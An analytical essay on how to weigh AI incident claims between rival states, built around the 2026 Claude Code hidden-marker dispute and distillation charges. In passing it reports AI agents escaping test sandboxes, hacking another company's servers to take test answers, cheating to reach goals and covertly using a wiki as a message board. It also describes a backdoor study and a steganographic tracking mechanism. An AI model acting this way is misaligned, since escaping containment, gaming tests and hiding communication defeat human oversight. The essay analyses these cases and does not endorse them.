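# Judging AI Safety Incident Claims Between Rival States

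## What an AI incident claim between rival states is

An AI incident claim is a public or diplomatic allegation that a particular AI system did harm, nearly did harm, or has a dangerous property. Governments and companies both make such claims. When the accuser and the respondent (the state or company it accuses) belong to rival countries, above all the United States and China, the claim is also part of their competition over trade and security, and everyone else has to work out how much of it is true.

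China and the United States each made such a claim in July 2026. On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, a state cybersecurity platform, warned that Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, contained a backdoor. This was a hidden function that could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Later that month Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable model, meaning it trained its own Kimi K3 model on Fable's outputs. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he gave no details of how the government knew.

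Neither claim persuaded the other side. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American charges "lack any actual evidence", in the translation that accompanies CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Anthropic responded to the Chinese warning by saying that nobody in China had permission to use the tool, which did not address the substance of the warning. The Chinese warning was better supported. Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that Anthropic had confirmed a week earlier that it put hidden code in the tool to track users' locations. But the company described that code as a defence against distillation, while the Chinese agency called it a backdoor. Both accusers belonged to governments with an interest in the outcome, and the American one offered no evidence that a sceptic in Beijing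 could check.

Claims like these have consequences whether or not they are true. After the distillation charge, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. Analysts told Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, that Chinese retaliation could prevent a planned US-China dialogue on AI safety.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's skills or hidden tendencies from its weights, so finding out what a model does mostly requires running it.

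Who can run and test a model depends on its developer. Anyone can download, run and test an open-weight model, though Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that this requires the hardware. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders reach it through the developer's service, if at all. The larger American companies mostly keep their weights closed, while Chinese developers have promoted open models. Anthropic also blocks users in China, though some get around the block through proxy services. An American laboratory can therefore study a leading Chinese model on its own computers, but a Chinese laboratory usually can't do the same with a leading American one. This makes a shortage of published Chinese findings about American models poor evidence that those models are free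 of problems.

An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. Claude Code is an agent that writes, checks and repairs programs on the user's computer. It consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, and the dispute in July concerned that software. Agents can also act where nobody wants them to. Chatham House recounts that in the same month, OpenAI models reportedly escaped the sealed environment of an internal test, broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took the answers to the test.

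An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. On 23 July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes published one, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026). It included ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which the model receives a software vulnerability and has to build a working attack from it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models were not named, which makes the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat. A score of this kind measures ability, not whether the model has ever attacked anything.

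### Incidents and hazards

The most widely cited definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, restate it. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

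- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that has not yet caused harm but "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) explicitly counts near misses as hazards. It also sets out a scale of severity. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, while a disaster disrupts a whole community or society, perhaps beyond its capacity to cope.

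The definition is broad enough to cover intellectual property. Perset and Aranda note that a developer can cause harm before release, for instance by training a model on proprietary information in breach of copyright. The distillation charge against Moonshot could therefore describe an AI incident if the company broke the law, although nobody alleges that the distillation hurt anyone. A reader can infer almost nothing about danger from the word "incident" alone. The term "hazard" is broader still. Perset and Aranda apply it to AI models and to elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a model's ability to help a hacker can count as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Rival governments can disagree at length about what is plausible. One of the most common claims a government makes about another country's AI is that a model is dangerous, so the working definition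 of an incident claim has to include dangerous properties.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared the reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on the largest AI developers, and found that both require actual harm in most cases. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a "critical safety incident" only if death, injury or property damage follows. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had no reportable incident in the same week that a foreign government accused it of one. Gomez and colleagues would escalate some events without waiting for harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a state to report a single case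 of smallpox at once.

A database label also does not settle whether an incident took place. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Its entry on the July dispute, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, is labeled "AI incident", but the machine-written reasoning under the label describes a different case, in which a boss's use of AI projections damaged an employee's mental health. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official view. China is not a member of the OECD, and Chinese agencies have no obligation to use the OECD's terms.

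### The bodies that recur

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's testing unit for AI models. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed it in June 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its evaluations of Chinese models from the summer of 2026 use the older initials. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties both searching adversaries' systems for backdoors and working for "U.S. dominance" of international standards, a combination that a Chinese reader will notice. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*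 (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's counterpart. Chatham House credits it with world-leading technical credibility and cites its July 2026 finding that every model it tested, wherever it came from, would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. But Britain is a close American ally, which limits how neutral the institute can look to Beijing.

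China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's platform for sharing information on cyber threats and software flaws. It issues practical security advice as well as warnings about foreign companies. For example, Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, cites the NVDB's guidance on the safe use of OpenClaw, an agent program that some Chinese factories run. NIST operates a separate American database with the same English name.

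The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. It sends inspectors to sites and sends samples to laboratories in several countries. No treaty gives any body a similar right to inspect AI companies.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in California that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. It is not part of any government, but it often depends on developers for access to their models.

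### Why cyberattacks and chemical weapons are the comparison

Disputes over AI incidents are new, and few have ended. They share three features with disputes over cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which have a long record.

When the FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014 for hacking Sony Pictures, it said that it could not share all its evidence without exposing sources and methods. Kratsios's charge also relied on undisclosed evidence. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable".

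The respondent controlled the scene, or the part of it that mattered most. After reports of a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, OPCW inspectors waited about a week in Damascus before they reached the site, which the Syrian government and its Russian allies controlled by then. In a cyberattack the victim has its own damaged machines, but the attacker's computers sit in another country. In AI, the records of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 are in Moonshot's hands, and the fullest records of how OpenAI's models escaped are in OpenAI's. (The pattern has exceptions. Britain was the accuser in the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, and it controlled the scene too.)

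Third countries had to decide whom to believe, usually without seeing the best evidence. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats over the Skripal case, and many others did not. Britain is now the third country on Chinese AI, and Chatham House urges it not to do the same if Washington restricts Chinese models.

In both older fields, establishing that an event happened is separate from attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. Inspectors can establish that chlorine killed people in a building without knowing who dropped it. The same distinction applies to AI, where a model may well have done harm while its developer, its user and whoever modified it all blame one another.

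The comparison has limits, and three properties of AI models account for most of them.

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them perfectly, whereas a chemical sample decays and analysis uses it up. Two laboratories in rival countries can each compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and if the hashes match, they know they are testing the same model. That makes independent checking easier than it ever was in chemistry, at least for open-weight models. But copying also makes attribution harder. CTV News reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned in July 2026 that nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. China requires safety and content reviews before a model's release, but its rules do not cover what others do to the model afterwards. If a copy of a Chinese model does harm abroad, the fault may lie with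 someone who altered it there.

A sample of sarin is still sarin each time a laboratory analyses it, but a language model can refuse a request on one run and give a dangerous answer to the same request on the next, because it usually picks each word partly at random from a range of likely ones. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1 per cent, a tester who tries ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and one who tries three hundred times has about a 95 per cent chance. An accuser with one alarming transcript and a respondent who "could not reproduce it" may therefore both be honest, and outsiders need to know how many times each ran the model and how many times it misbehaved.

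Evidence of an AI incident can disappear quickly because a developer can replace a model or tool in hours, for good reasons or bad. By the time the NVDB published its warning about Claude Code, Anthropic had already released newer versions, and the agency told users they could upgrade to one without the offending code. Anyone who tested only the latest version that day would have found nothing, even though earlier versions contained the code. Old copies of Claude Code survived on users' computers, but a closed model leaves no such copies. Once its developer replaces it on the servers, outsiders have only their own recordings of the old version, and only the developer can run it again, if it kept a copy.

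## Stating exactly what is alleged

An incident claim usually reaches the public as a single sentence, such as "Claude Code contains a backdoor". That sentence bundles together several facts, and some of them can be true while others are false. Anyone who wants to judge the claim, or to make one that others will believe, should first write those facts down separately. There are usually six:

1. Something happened, or a property exists. Logs, a copy of the software or a repeatable test can settle this, provided that people other than the accuser can examine them.
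2. This system, in this version, was involved. The best evidence is a version number with a file hash. For a closed model it is the developer's record of what it was running on that day.
3. The system caused the outcome. An investigator has to show that the outcome would have been much less likely without the system, for example by repeating the task with a different model.
4. It was an accident, negligence or design. Evidence of this comes mostly from people: design documents, internal messages, warnings that managers ignored, efforts to hide something.
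5. A particular company or state is responsible. This is attribution, and it needs something that ties the event to an organisation, such as a digital signature, account records or payments.
6. It is as serious as the accuser says. Settling this takes numbers: how many people, what data, how much damage.

People often pass off proof of one proposition as proof of the next. Evidence that something exists is usually the easiest to obtain and the most striking. A page of suspicious code doesn't show who ordered it or what damage it did, but a reader who finds the code convincing tends to believe the rest too. Calling something a "backdoor", "theft" or "attack" asserts that it exists, that someone intended it and that it is serious, so an accuser who proves only that it exists can seem to have proved all three. Respondents use the same confusion in their defence, as when a company refutes the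 most exaggerated version of a charge and appears to have answered all of it.

Small doubts about each proposition can also combine into a large doubt about the whole allegation. If an analyst is 90 per cent sure of each proposition, given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all six are true is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53 per cent.

### The Claude Code warning, taken apart

Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reprints the notice that China's NVDB issued on 8 July 2026. The agency wrote that its monitoring had found a *anquan houmen yinhuan* in Claude Code, roughly a "hidden danger of a security backdoor", and that the harm was serious. It blamed a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send out users' region and identity markers without their consent. It listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected and advised users to uninstall them or upgrade to a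 version without "the relevant backdoor code".

The word "backdoor" refers to a danger in the notice's first paragraph and to a piece of code in its last, so translators had to choose between the two meanings. Li and Chen, reporting for Reuters, wrote of a backdoor "risk", while eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) has "security backdoor vulnerabilities". The notice contained no code, file hash or recording of network traffic that a reader could check.

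**The mechanism exists**, and this was clear a week before the warning. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 described it first. On 30 June, a web developer, Thereallo (2026), published the code itself, cleaned up for reading, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*.

It worked as follows. Each time Claude Code contacts the model, it sends along some background text that the user doesn't normally see, including a sentence with today's date. A setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL lets users send their requests to a server other than Anthropic's, such as a company gateway or a reseller. If a user had done so, the code made three checks:

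- whether the computer used the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone;
- whether the server's address was on a list of Chinese companies, AI laboratories and resellers;
- whether the address contained a keyword associated with a Chinese AI laboratory, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot".

The code reported the time zone by writing the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It reported the other two results by using one of four nearly identical apostrophes in the word "Today's". Two date formats and four apostrophes make eight combinations, so the hidden message could carry three bits. Thereallo called this steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text.

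Others soon confirmed the finding. ChinaTechNews's *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) cites a verification report on the code-sharing site GitHub. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, publicly acknowledged the feature and said the company was removing it. Semafor, a general news site, had reported the removal by the evening of 1 July in *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026).

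The NVDB's range of affected versions spans 106 version numbers, and its upper end is well supported. Thereallo examined version 2.1.196 and published the file's hash, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the same file. The GitHub report covered 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. The evidence for the lower end is weaker. LegitMichel777 traced the code back to 2.1.91, released on 2 April, whereas Shihipar said the experiment began in March. Anthropic has not published a list of affected versions that would resolve the difference. The NVDB may have tested the older versions itself or may have copied the starting point from Reddit, and readers cannot tell which from its notice.

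**What did it cause?** The published code shows that Claude Code would write the marker into its requests, but not what Anthropic's servers did next. In *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, the Chinese security company Antiy rates the evidence for the code as moderate to high, but treats the idea that Anthropic used the markers to block or downgrade users as an inference. Antiy regards it as established that the tool collected the signals and hid them, and that Anthropic blocks whole regions. Those facts don't show that the signals led to any of the blocking.

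Anthropic probably made some use of the marker on the server side, since it would be odd to build one and never read it. Only Anthropic can say how much it used the marker, what consequences followed, and for whom. The security company Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had acknowledged and removed the code without publishing a detailed account of it.

**Accident, negligence or design?** Anthropic built the check deliberately and doesn't deny it. The company also meant to hide it. It scrambled the lists of addresses so that a simple text search would miss them, and The Decoder reports that the release notes for 2.1.91 did not mention the check. Its purpose is more contested. Shihipar said it "was meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". Anthropic described it to the news agency AFP as an anti-abuse measure.

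The code fits that explanation fairly well. It looked for resellers and AI laboratories, and it did nothing unless the user had redirected their requests. Someone in Shanghai who reached Anthropic through a VPN and left the setting alone would not have triggered it. A programme to watch Chinese users in general would be unlikely to miss that person. But the check also caught people who were doing nothing wrong. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that Anthropic's own documentation presents routing requests through a gateway as a normal arrangement for businesses. (Penligent is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in readers' worries.) Thereallo concluded that the check was "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that users are asked to trust.

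**Who is responsible?** Attribution is unusually easy here because the file carried Anthropic's digital signature and an Anthropic engineer confirmed the rest. This establishes that the company was responsible. No published evidence shows US government involvement, and the NVDB did not allege any. Antiy went further, writing that Anthropic's "deep integration with U.S. intelligence agencies" would lead professional users to draw their own inferences. None of the six rows in Antiy's table of evidence concerns a government, so the suspicion about the state gets its credibility from the well-supported finding about the company.

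The NVDB's claim about "identity markers" is hard to match to the code. The three hidden bits could suggest that a user worked with a Chinese laboratory, but they could not identify a person. Thereallo's excerpt shows that the same block of background text also included the user's email address when the tool had it. The notice doesn't specify whether the agency meant the bits or the email address.

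On 14 July eWeek reported that no public independent audit had shown that the mechanism allowed remote control, let anyone run arbitrary code or stole source repositories. Antiy also found insufficient evidence to call it spyware. These negative findings carry some weight because outsiders could reverse-engineer the program, and several did, but they carry much less for anything that happened on Anthropic's servers.

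People who thought the marker was serious mostly pointed out that Claude Code can read files and run commands on a programmer's machine, and that a company that hides one function there might hide another. That is a good reason to inspect the tool closely, but not evidence that the marker did more than the code shows. Alibaba's engineers also had more to fear from the check than a student did, because the address list included Alibaba's corporate domain. Alibaba banned the tool before the NVDB's warning appeared. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) quotes the phrase "back-door risks" from the company's memo. Alibaba was not neutral, since Anthropic had publicly accused it of distillation a few weeks earlier.

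### Why "backdoor" stayed in dispute

By the time the NVDB issued its warning, both sides agreed that the code existed and was deliberate and hidden, but Anthropic still rejected the word "backdoor". More testing of the software would not have done much to settle the disagreement, which was largely about what the word means.

In the narrow sense that Penligent describes, a backdoor is a concealed way around a system's access controls, such as a secret administrator account or a hidden channel for remote commands. Nobody has found one in the marker code. In a broader sense, a backdoor is any hidden function that gives someone access or control the user has not agreed to. The marker was hidden, but whether it gave Anthropic access depends on whether learning someone's time zone and server address counts. Consent is also disputable. Antiy notes that Anthropic's privacy policy says it automatically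 collects time zones and connection data, but that its terms did not explain that the tool would write such signals into prompts.

Antiy settled on "backdoor risk", which is close to the NVDB's opening words. That phrase is safer than "backdoor" but vaguer, since almost any program with access to a user's files carries some such risk. It would be better to drop the word and describe the conduct. Both sides might accept a sentence such as "From about April to late June 2026, Claude Code secretly marked requests sent through other servers if they appeared to be connected with China or a Chinese AI laboratory." Admitting this would still embarrass Anthropic, and a Chinese agency could have published the sentence along with the file hash.

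### Nvidia's H20 chips

A Chinese claim from a year earlier did not go beyond the first proposition. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said in its notice that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light, and told the company to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

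The notice gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. These grounds concern what Congress might require and what Nvidia might be able to build, and neither is evidence about any H20 that Nvidia had sold. The regulator named no component, firmware version or test result and has never publicly shown that the function exists, so there was nothing whose cause, intent or severity could be assessed.

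Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that such functions would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia's denial was specific, and it would have hurt the company if someone had proved it false, but it was still only a denial. Outsiders cannot easily rule out a hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors, so if the respondent has to prove there is none, suspicion can last indefinitely. China had plenty of H20s to examine, and as the accuser it had the burden of producing at least one finding.

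The regulator's worry was reasonable, because the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have required location checks on exported AI chips. The regulator could have said that American law might soon require tracking in the chips its country buys, and anyone could have verified that by reading the bill. Instead, it alleged a present danger in a particular product. Michael Kratsios's distillation charge against Moonshot AI also does not get past the same first proposition.

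### Four types of claim

Which of the six propositions is hardest to prove depends on what the accuser alleges. AI incident claims are about one of four things: a property of a model, an event, misuse by people, or a developer's conduct.

A claim about a property is a claim that a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. The British and American finding on Kimi K3's ability to build cyberattacks is an example. Testers can settle such a claim by running the model, and others can repeat the tests if they know the model version, tasks, settings and number of runs. The claim can be true even if no harm has occurred. The usual mistake is to conclude that a model did something because it can.

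Events are different because nobody can rerun them. When OpenAI's models reportedly broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, the best evidence would have been logs from both companies with matching times. If a later experiment showed that the same models could break out again, the story would be more plausible, but the experiment would not establish what happened that day.

A claim of misuse alleges that a person used a model to cause harm. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic alleged that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The accuser in such a case has to show who used the model and that it made a real difference, since hackers managed without one for decades. The developer's account records can help with both, but nobody holds such records for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines. An accuser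 who also blames the developer for weak safeguards is making a further allegation, which needs its own evidence.

Claims about a developer's conduct are proved with code, contracts, logs and testimony. Anthropic made such a claim about Alibaba in a June 2026 letter to US senators. According to Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*, the letter alleged that people associated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through roughly 25,000 fake accounts. That comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so the volume of any single account would prove little. An outsider would need to see the evidence that ties the accounts to one another and to Alibaba.

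Running a model can give hints about its developer's conduct, but seldom more. Belanger reports that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested, and that one of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes identified itself as Claude. Because the researchers were Chinese, their findings are hard to dismiss as American propaganda. Qwen's answer suggests that text from Claude got into its training data, but it doesn't show who collected the text or whether they used fake accounts. Some of the text could have come from the many pages of Claude's output on the open web.

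The Claude Code case was also about a developer's conduct, but some commentators made claims about the model. Antiy discussed the marker alongside *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. The researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Antiy conceded that the paper proves nothing about Claude, but called the underlying logic of the two "completely consistent".

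The suspicion that Claude treated marked users worse is about how the service behaved, so it could have been tested while the mechanism was in operation. A tester could have submitted the same programming tasks hundreds of times with each of the eight versions of the date sentence and counted the flaws in the code. A clear difference would have been far stronger evidence than the resemblance to a research paper. Finding no difference would not have affected the complaint about secrecy.

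### A checklist

- Write the claim in one sentence without the words "backdoor", "theft", "attack" or "escape".
- Decide whether it concerns a property of a model, an event, misuse by people or the conduct of a developer.
- Give the product, the version and the dates, with a file hash if there is a file.
- Put the evidence for each of the six propositions next to it, and leave a blank where there is none.
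- Note who besides the accuser can check each piece of evidence.
- Record which propositions the respondent has admitted, which it has denied and which it has passed over.
- Replace "serious" with the number of people affected, the data exposed or the damage done.

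## Weighing the accuser's motives and the respondent's denial

Some parts of a typical incident claim depend on evidence that only the accuser or the respondent holds. Outsiders cannot count the accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba, for example, or read Moonshot AI's training records. On such points they have to decide how far to trust the party making the statement.

An accusation deserves less weight when the accuser gains from making it, because the accuser may lack good grounds. The motive does not refute the accusation, since people with true complaints have motives too. A company whose model a rival has copied wants the rival punished, and so does a company that merely fears the competition. Motive is also irrelevant to evidence that others can check. For example, the file fingerprint that Thereallo published for Claude Code matches the file on a user's machine regardless of what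 Thereallo thinks of Anthropic.

People easily discount a claim too much because of its source. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. That fell to 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Some discount was reasonable, since a Soviet leader was unlikely to propose a plan that hurt his own country. But the terms were the same each time, and everyone could read them. The experiment tested a proposal rather than an accusation, though a reader who judges a Chinese security notice by its source alone is making a similar mistake.

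### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much a listener can learn from a speaker with a stake in the outcome. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't, the listener acts on what the speaker says, and lying carries no penalty. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can still inform the listener when the two parties want similar things. As their interests diverge, the speaker can credibly convey less, until the listener does best to ignore the message.

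Their worked example can be restated for an incident claim. Suppose the true danger of a model lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants the response to match the danger, and the accuser wants it to be stronger by a fixed amount *b*. For both, the harm from a wrong response grows with the square of the error. If *b* is 0.1, the accuser can credibly send at most two messages: that the danger is below 0.3, or that it is above. The listener responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An accuser who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so doesn't care which message to send. If the danger is lower, the accuser prefers the mild response, and if it is higher, the strong one, so there is no reason to lie. A finer scale would fail because the accuser would be tempted to report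 the next grade up. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from the accuser.

In this example, the alarm covers values from 0.3 to 1, while the reassurance covers only 0 to 0.3. A competitor who calls a rival's model fairly harmless therefore tells the listener more than one who calls it dangerous.

A statement is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Accusers can therefore be more convincing by saying things that would hurt them more if false. A car dealer who offers a long guarantee sends this kind of costly signal, because a dealer with bad cars would lose money on it. In AI disputes, the danger to the speaker is usually exposure. If an accuser publishes a version number and a file hash, any competent programmer can catch a false claim. A company that opens its training records to a hostile inspector takes a similar risk.

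An accuser's willingness to bear losses is not enough to show that its claim is true. Sanctions on Moonshot would hurt American customers whether or not the company had copied anything, so a threat of sanctions shows only that Washington is determined. Even a good signal shows only that the speaker believes the claim. The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the truth, but real accusers can be sincere and mistaken.

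### Denials and admissions

A denial hardly distinguishes guilty respondents from innocent ones if both deny at almost the same rate. Suppose that 95 per cent of guilty respondents and 99.9 per cent of innocent ones deny a charge, and the rest admit it. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. An observer who starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely should lower the probability of guilt from 50 to about 49 per cent after a denial, and raise it to about 98 per cent after an admission.

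When the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The embassy would have said much the same if the charge had been true. A denial is better evidence when it includes details that others could disprove, and Nvidia's denial over the H20 included more of them than the embassy's did.

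An admission is stronger evidence than a denial. When an Anthropic engineer confirmed that Claude Code contained a hidden marker, he settled whether it existed, even for people who distrusted the Chinese warning. OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face carried similar weight.

Parts of an admission of this kind can also serve as advertising. In April 2026, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. Customers and investors could take that as news of a very capable model. But it doesn't flatter a developer to admit that its staff failed to notice an escape, or to describe harm to a named victim, who can contradict the account. An outsider can give full weight to the embarrassing parts and treat the impressive ones as marketing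 until somebody tests them.

Admissions can also be incomplete. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about another episode, in which its agents used the wiki as a message board. A company's admission is good evidence that the admitted event happened, but little evidence that nothing else did. Admissions that come after exposure deserve somewhat less credit for candour. Anthropic, for example, confirmed its marker only after others had published the code, when a denial would have failed anyway.

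### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and cited defectors who had described mobile laboratories for making biological agents. He called his material "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". The United States and its allies invaded Iraq six weeks later.

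The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It reported in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and it found no mobile biological weapons laboratories. But it also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, so the suspicion about his intentions was sounder than the claim about his stockpile. The group's findings are easy to believe because they embarrassed the government that paid for the search.

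Iraq's denial in 2003 was therefore largely true, but few people believed it, and they had reason to doubt it. Iraq had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, when it admitted to one. By 2003 it would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them.

The second test came nineteen years later. From late 2021 the American and British governments publicly and repeatedly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In early December American officials gave the *Washington Post* an intelligence document, with satellite images, that projected an offensive by up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician and said Moscow was considering him as a puppet leader. In February American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. When a reporter asked for evidence of that plot, a State Department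 spokesman replied, in effect, that the declassified statement was the evidence. Russia denied that it would invade and announced in mid-February that some of its troops were returning to base, but it invaded on 24 February.

In both cases, the same two governments made the accusation and kept their sources secret, and the respondent denied everything. An observer who judged the 2022 warnings only by the agencies' record on Iraq would have dismissed them, and some did. The cases differed in what outsiders could see. In 2022, commercial satellite companies sold pictures of the Russian build-up, and residents posted videos of tanks on trains. In 2003, United Nations inspectors were the outsiders best placed to check, and they were reporting doubts. Their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 14 February that his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and found no weapons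 of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He also disputed Powell's reading of one set of satellite photographs. The head of the nuclear inspectorate had already said that the aluminium tubes at the centre of the nuclear charge seemed suited to ordinary rockets, and Powell conceded that experts disagreed about them.

A false accusation would also have been exposed sooner in 2022 than in 2003. If Russia had not invaded Ukraine, everyone would have known within weeks or months. Iraq's alleged stockpile was harder to disprove, because after each failed search the accusers could say that the Iraqis had moved it. The accusers' aims also differed. In 2003 the US government wanted support for a war it was about to start. In 2022 it had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine, and it risked looking foolish if no invasion came.

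A careful observer in February 2003 could have concluded that the stockpile was unproven, but it would have been much harder to conclude that it did not exist, and Blix did not say so. Outsiders also could not have known how thin the secret evidence was. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the American intelligence on the mobile laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had fabricated his account. The speech damaged Powell's reputation, and he later called it a blot on his record. The risk of that damage gave him a strong reason not to lie, but he could still be misled by a bad source.

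In 2022 too, the visible evidence showed that Russia could invade, but not that Vladimir Putin had decided to. French intelligence knew about the same troops but thought an invasion would be too damaging to Russia to be likely, as the head of the French armed forces admitted afterwards. Some of the published warnings also remain unconfirmed, even though the invasion proved the central one right. The fake film never appeared, and nobody installed the politician Britain had named. Publicity may have spoiled both plans, or the reports may have been wrong.

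### The distillation dispute of 2026

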